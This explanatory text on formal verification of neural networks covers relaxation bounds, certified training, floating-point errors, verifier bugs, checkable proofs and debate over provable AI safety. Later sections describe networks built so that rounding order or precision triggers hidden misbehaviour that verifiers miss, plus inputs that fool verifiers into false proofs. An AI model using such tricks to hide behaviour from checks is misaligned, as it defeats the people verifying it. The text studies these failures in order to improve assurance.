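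A negative bound can turn positive without any change to the network. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, bound sigmoid and tanh neurons with straight lines that touch the curve at a tangent point. Many tangent points give valid lines, so they automated the search for good ones. This raised the lower bound by an average of 25% over earlier methods and let them prove some properties that had been "unknown".

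### A negative bound is weak evidence of danger

A sound verifier fails on every false property, so a failure makes it somewhat more likely that the property is false. How much more likely depends on how often the verifier fails on true properties. Suppose 10 of 100 properties are false, and the verifier fails on all of them and on 72 of the 90 true ones. Then 10 of the 82 failures are real violations, so a failure raises the probability of a violation only from 10% to about 12%.

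A relaxed verifier can fail mostly on properties that are true. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) studies networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. On an MNIST network, its semidefinite method raised the share of certified images from 1% to 88%. So for at least 87% of all the images, the network was robust but had previously lacked a certificate. On a CIFAR-10 network, the certified share rose from 6% to 40%.

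### Ranking networks by their bounds

A function with a higher relaxed bound can have a lower true minimum. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the three-input example, whose true minimum is 0.5. On the same box, the function x1 − 0.2 has no ReLUs to relax, so its bound of −0.2 is exact. Ranking the two by their bounds would put x1 − 0.2, which violates its property, ahead of the three-input example, which satisfies it.

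This has happened with trained networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) compared bounds on the robust error of three MNIST classifiers at a radius of 0.1. The networks are named after their training methods. LP-NN was trained with a linear relaxation, Grad-NN with a bound on its gradient, and PGD-NN on attacked images.

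| Network | Attack (at least) | Fast semidefinite method (at most) | Full semidefinite solver (at most) | Triangle relaxation (at most) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-NN | 14.43% | 16.32% | 18% | 97% |
| LP-NN | 18.73% | 18.97% | 20% | 22% |
| PGD-NN | 9% | 67% | 20% | 78% |

Judged by the triangle relaxation, LP-NN looks far safer than Grad-NN. In fact Grad-NN is the more robust of the two on these images, because its error is at most 16.32% and that of LP-NN is at least 18.73%. The ranking is justified because the two ranges don't overlap. PGD-NN's error lies between 9% and about 20%, so it could be better or worse than either. (The full solver's figures come from a random 1,000 test images, which adds a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points.)

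### The relaxed minimiser and the worst input

When a verifier fails, it is natural to look at the point where the relaxed problem attains its minimum and treat it as the network's weak spot. A network with two ReLUs shows what can go wrong. For x between −1 and 1, let

f(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 1. The first ReLU has a positive weight, so overstating its output would only raise the objective. The second has a negative weight, so the relaxed minimum uses the largest output its triangle allows, (x + 1)/4. The relaxed problem therefore minimises 0.6 + ReLU(x) − 3(x + 1)/4, which is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −0.15 but the true value is 0.6. An engineer who collected more training data near x = 0 would be targeting the wrong part of the input range.

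The relaxed minimiser is still useful because it shows where the relaxation is loose. At x = 0, the relaxation lets the second ReLU output 1/4 while the first outputs 0. In the actual network, the second output y2 is never more than half the first output y1, so adding y2 ≤ y1/2 excludes the false point. Twice this inequality plus the triangle's limit on y2 gives 3y2 ≤ y1 + (x + 1)/4, so f ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/4 ≥ 0.1. This bound is exact. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same idea to semidefinite relaxations. Its method repeatedly adds linear constraints to exclude false minimisers, and the relaxation gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

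### Gaps on other inputs

The relaxation gap depends on the input set as well as the network. Take the three-input function on boxes of radius 0.1. Around (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the order of the inputs can't change, so every ReLU is stable and the gap is 0. Around (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), all six ReLUs are unstable. The true minimum there is 2.1 and the triangle bound is 1.9, so the gap is 0.2. Testing only boxes with well-separated inputs would show no gap.

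Even if the gap is small on a random sample of test inputs, it may be large on an input that an adversary chooses or on another network. The triangle bound was within about three percentage points of the attack's result on LP-NN but more than 80 points away on Grad-NN.

### Training against a bound

Certified training changes the weights to raise a relaxed bound. The bound can rise because p* rises or because the gap between p* and the bound shrinks, and the bound alone does not show which happened. It can rise even if p* falls.

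For example, let g be the three-input function and suppose training can adjust a single number k between 0 and 1 in the network

f(x) = k g(x) + 0.1(1 − k).

The network's true minimum is 0.1 + 0.4k, and its triangle bound is 0.1 − 0.6k. Training that starts at k = 1 and maximises the bound will move k to 0, which raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.1 but lowers the true minimum from 0.5 to 0.1. The final bound is a valid proof, which this relaxation could not provide at k = 1. But the bound's increase of 0.6 does not measure an improvement in the true minimum. The final network also ignores its input, which is an extreme version of the accuracy loss that certified training causes.

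Measuring the effect of training on p* requires an attack and a different, tighter bound. On Grad-NN and LP-NN, the fast semidefinite method and the attack left ranges of 1.9 and 0.24 percentage points, respectively, which are narrow enough to compare the training methods.

A sound bound never exceeds p*, however hard one optimises, but an estimate without a guarantee can. Selecting networks by their estimates makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose 100 networks all have p* = −0.01, and a faulty verifier adds an independent error to each, drawn uniformly between −0.02 and 0.02. About 25 of the networks will get a non-negative result, which is a false proof. The network with the highest result will almost certainly be one of them, even though the verifier gives a false proof for only about a quarter of the networks.

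### Settling a single instance

The worst-case theorems don't prevent us from learning p* on a particular network. If an attack reaches the value U, the relaxation gap is at most U − L.

The simplest test is to run the real network on the input part of the relaxed solution. If the output equals L, the upper and lower bounds meet and p* = L. In the two-ReLU example with the added inequality, the relaxed minimiser is x = 1 with ReLU outputs of 1 and 1/2. The real network has the same ReLU outputs at x = 1 and returns f = 0.1.

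Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, use the rank-one test for semidefinite relaxations to find how far the output of a network with one hidden layer can move when the input moves by at most ε in Euclidean distance:

1. Solve a semidefinite program that gives an upper bound on the change.
2. Compute the rank of the matrix that solves the dual program. If it is one, the bound is exact.
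3. Read an input off this matrix. It is a worst-case input, and running the network on it should reproduce the bound.

On a random network with three inputs and six ReLUs, the bound for ε = 0.1 was 0.1088, and the extracted input changed the output by 0.1088. A second test used an MNIST classifier with 500 ReLUs, which was too large to handle directly. For one image of a 2 and the same ε, all but 26 ReLUs were stable, and replacing the stable ones with linear formulas left the network's behaviour on the ball unchanged. Solving the reduced problem took 2,289 seconds and gave a bound of 0.1416. The solution again had rank one, and the extracted input changed the output by the same amount as the bound. Since changing the label would require an output change of at least 0.1485, no input in the ball changes it.

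A higher rank doesn't show that the bound is loose. For example, the minimum of 1 − x² for x between −1 and 1 is 0. The relaxation replaces x² with a number X that can be anything from x² to 1, so its minimum is also 0 and the bound is exact. But a solver may return x = 0 and X = 1, a solution of rank two, even though 1 − x² reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 0. This can happen when several inputs tie for the minimum, because the solver may return a mixture of them.

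Dvijotham and colleagues give a condition that uses a local minimum instead, such as the point where an attack stopped. Suppose the network has one hidden layer and no neuron is about to switch at that point. They prove that the point is a global minimum, and the relaxation exact, if the gradient and the neurons' distances from switching are large enough relative to the size of the input set and to the weights that make f non-convex.

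For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − b) with x between −1 and 1, the condition at x = 1 requires the neuron's input, 1 − b, to be at least 1/2. It holds for b = 0.2, where the minimum is 0.2, but fails for b = 0.9, where the minimum is 0.9 and the basic semidefinite relaxation returns about 0.72. Adding the neuron's output range to the relaxation closes this gap even though the condition still fails, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for exactness.

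They expected the condition to hold often on networks trained on attacked images, since this training tends to make a network linear near the worst inputs. But on PGD-NN, the fast method left 67% of images uncertified, compared with about 20% for the full solver, so its bound was not exact on many images. It was much faster, taking 130 seconds per image instead of about 8,100.

### Rounding errors

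Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. Rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong and can also make the network that runs differ from the network in the proof.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, got a complete verifier, MIPVerify, to produce false proofs of robustness for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They looked for images where p* is barely positive, because rounding errors can decide the label near such an image. These images exist for any continuous network that is robust on some images of a class but doesn't assign every image to that class, since p* changes continuously from positive to negative as a robust image is gradually changed into one with another label. They found inputs that changed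 the label in PyTorch although the verifier had ruled them out, and they needed different inputs for different implementations of the same convolution. They also constructed networks on which rounding errors led CROWN, an incomplete verifier, to wrong results.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed networks that cause numerical errors in the optimisation solver that some verifiers rely on. Verifiers based only on bound propagation were not vulnerable, because they can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

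Careful rounding inside the verifier keeps the proof valid only for the mathematical network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the deployed network is a different function, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 equals 1, but 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 0 because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and the first order returns [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 returned by hardware that uses the second order. Graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next.

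To test this, Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of its arithmetic. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly in ordinary conditions and 0.11% in the triggering conditions. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on several altered networks. All ten configurations missed the hidden behaviour in the precision test and the hardest order test, but found it in the easiest order test. The hardest order-dependent network never showed the hidden behaviour in the eight environments they tried, so the failure the verifiers missed there was possible but never observed.

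Rounding usually matters much less than it does in these networks, which were built to deceive. A standard bound limits the error in adding n numbers, in any order, to about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 6 × 10^−8 in single precision. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound is about 0.006. If this were the only source of error, a property proven with a margin of 0.01 would still hold, but one proven with a margin of 0.001 might not. A real network also carries errors from earlier layers, and some fast convolution algorithms don't compute plain sums. When the terms are as large as 2^53, the bound is too large to be useful.

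Szász and colleagues think that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the environment they run in, such as a fixed precision and order of operations. Both they and Jia and Rinard mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, provided they don't overflow, but the verifier then has to analyse the quantized network itself. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, found that robustness doesn't change monotonically with the number of bits, so a proof for an 8-bit version does not carry over to a version with more or fewer bits.

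Whether an input is a counterexample also depends on the arithmetic. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the network's output there missed the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise another tool's proof. For a deployed system, the conclusive test is to run the input on that system.

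### Bugs and checkable proofs

Ordinary programming errors can be just as damaging. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The counts ranged from 1 each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. The published totals combine the two kinds of failure, so they do not show how many were false proofs.

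Problems with planted counterexamples, like those in SoundnessBench, catch some false proofs that comparing tools would miss. Zhou and colleagues mixed these problems with ordinary ones so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. In the set that Kaulen and colleagues describe from the 2025 competition, every property was false, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. Passing such a test does not prove that a verifier is sound.

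A more thorough remedy is a verifier that outputs a checkable proof, such as the multipliers of the dual methods. The user then needs to trust only the checker, a separate and much simpler program. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − x/2, the bound for a multiplier μ is −|μ − 1/2|. If the optimiser returns 0.5000001 because of rounding, the checker gets −0.0000001 and can't confirm that the minimum is at least 0. Replacing the multiplier with 1/2 gives a bound of exactly 0, which the checker can confirm in exact arithmetic regardless of how the multiplier was found.

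Proofs can be large and slow to check. A branch-and-bound proof with a million leaves and 1,000 multipliers per leaf contains a billion numbers, which take up 8 gigabytes at 8 bytes each and can take more as exact fractions. The checker has to process every leaf in exact or carefully rounded arithmetic, which is slower than the arithmetic graphics processors are built for. Unless NP = coNP, some true properties have no short proof.

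Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof production works only with a specific underlying verifier, so it can't be used to check most others. Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that exact mixed-integer solvers were slow and that nobody had applied them to neural networks. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof applies only to the mathematical network, unless it also models the arithmetic used in deployment.

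### What the specification leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs and the property in its specification. The MNIST result of Ebihara and colleagues covers one image of a 2 and changes of Euclidean length at most 0.1, about 1% of the image's own length. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a change of that size is less than one grey level per pixel. Shifting the digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is a far larger change than the proof covers, although a person would still read the digit as a 2.

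The property can also be too weak. A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" never changes its label, so it satisfies every robustness property of this kind. If a network misclassifies an image, a robustness proof for that label shows only that the network gives the same wrong label to every perturbed version the property covers.

The specification language can also limit what a verdict establishes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original format could not express properties that involve several networks, such as a requirement that a compressed network stay close to the original. Its syntax was also not fully defined, and each tool parsed it slightly differently, so a tool could in principle prove a slightly different property from the one the user wrote. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports several networks and nonlinear operations.

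### Proofs for advanced AI

Supporters of verification argue that tests cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical systems need. König and colleagues point out that a defence against one type of attack may fail against a new one, while a proof covers every input in the specified set. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that provable compliance with human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They propose that AI systems help find the proofs and turn what a network has learned into code that is easier to verify. A simple checker would confirm each proof, so nobody would have to trust the system that found it. The proposal partly avoids the hardness results, which concern arbitrary networks rather than programs designed to be verifiable.

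According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), such a guarantee would require a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof relative to that model.

Andrew Dickson objects to this programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs concern symbols in a model, and that the physical world is too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees about what an AI system will do in it. Better proof search would not remove this problem. Szász and colleagues give an example much closer to the network, in which the verifiers they tested missed changes in behaviour caused only by the order in which numbers were added.

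Current results support a narrower use. The collision-avoidance networks take five numerical inputs, and verifiers can now prove in minutes that their outputs follow short written rules. Such a proof can remove one source of failure from an aircraft, but it takes other evidence to show that the sensors supply the right five numbers and that following the rules keeps aircraft apart.
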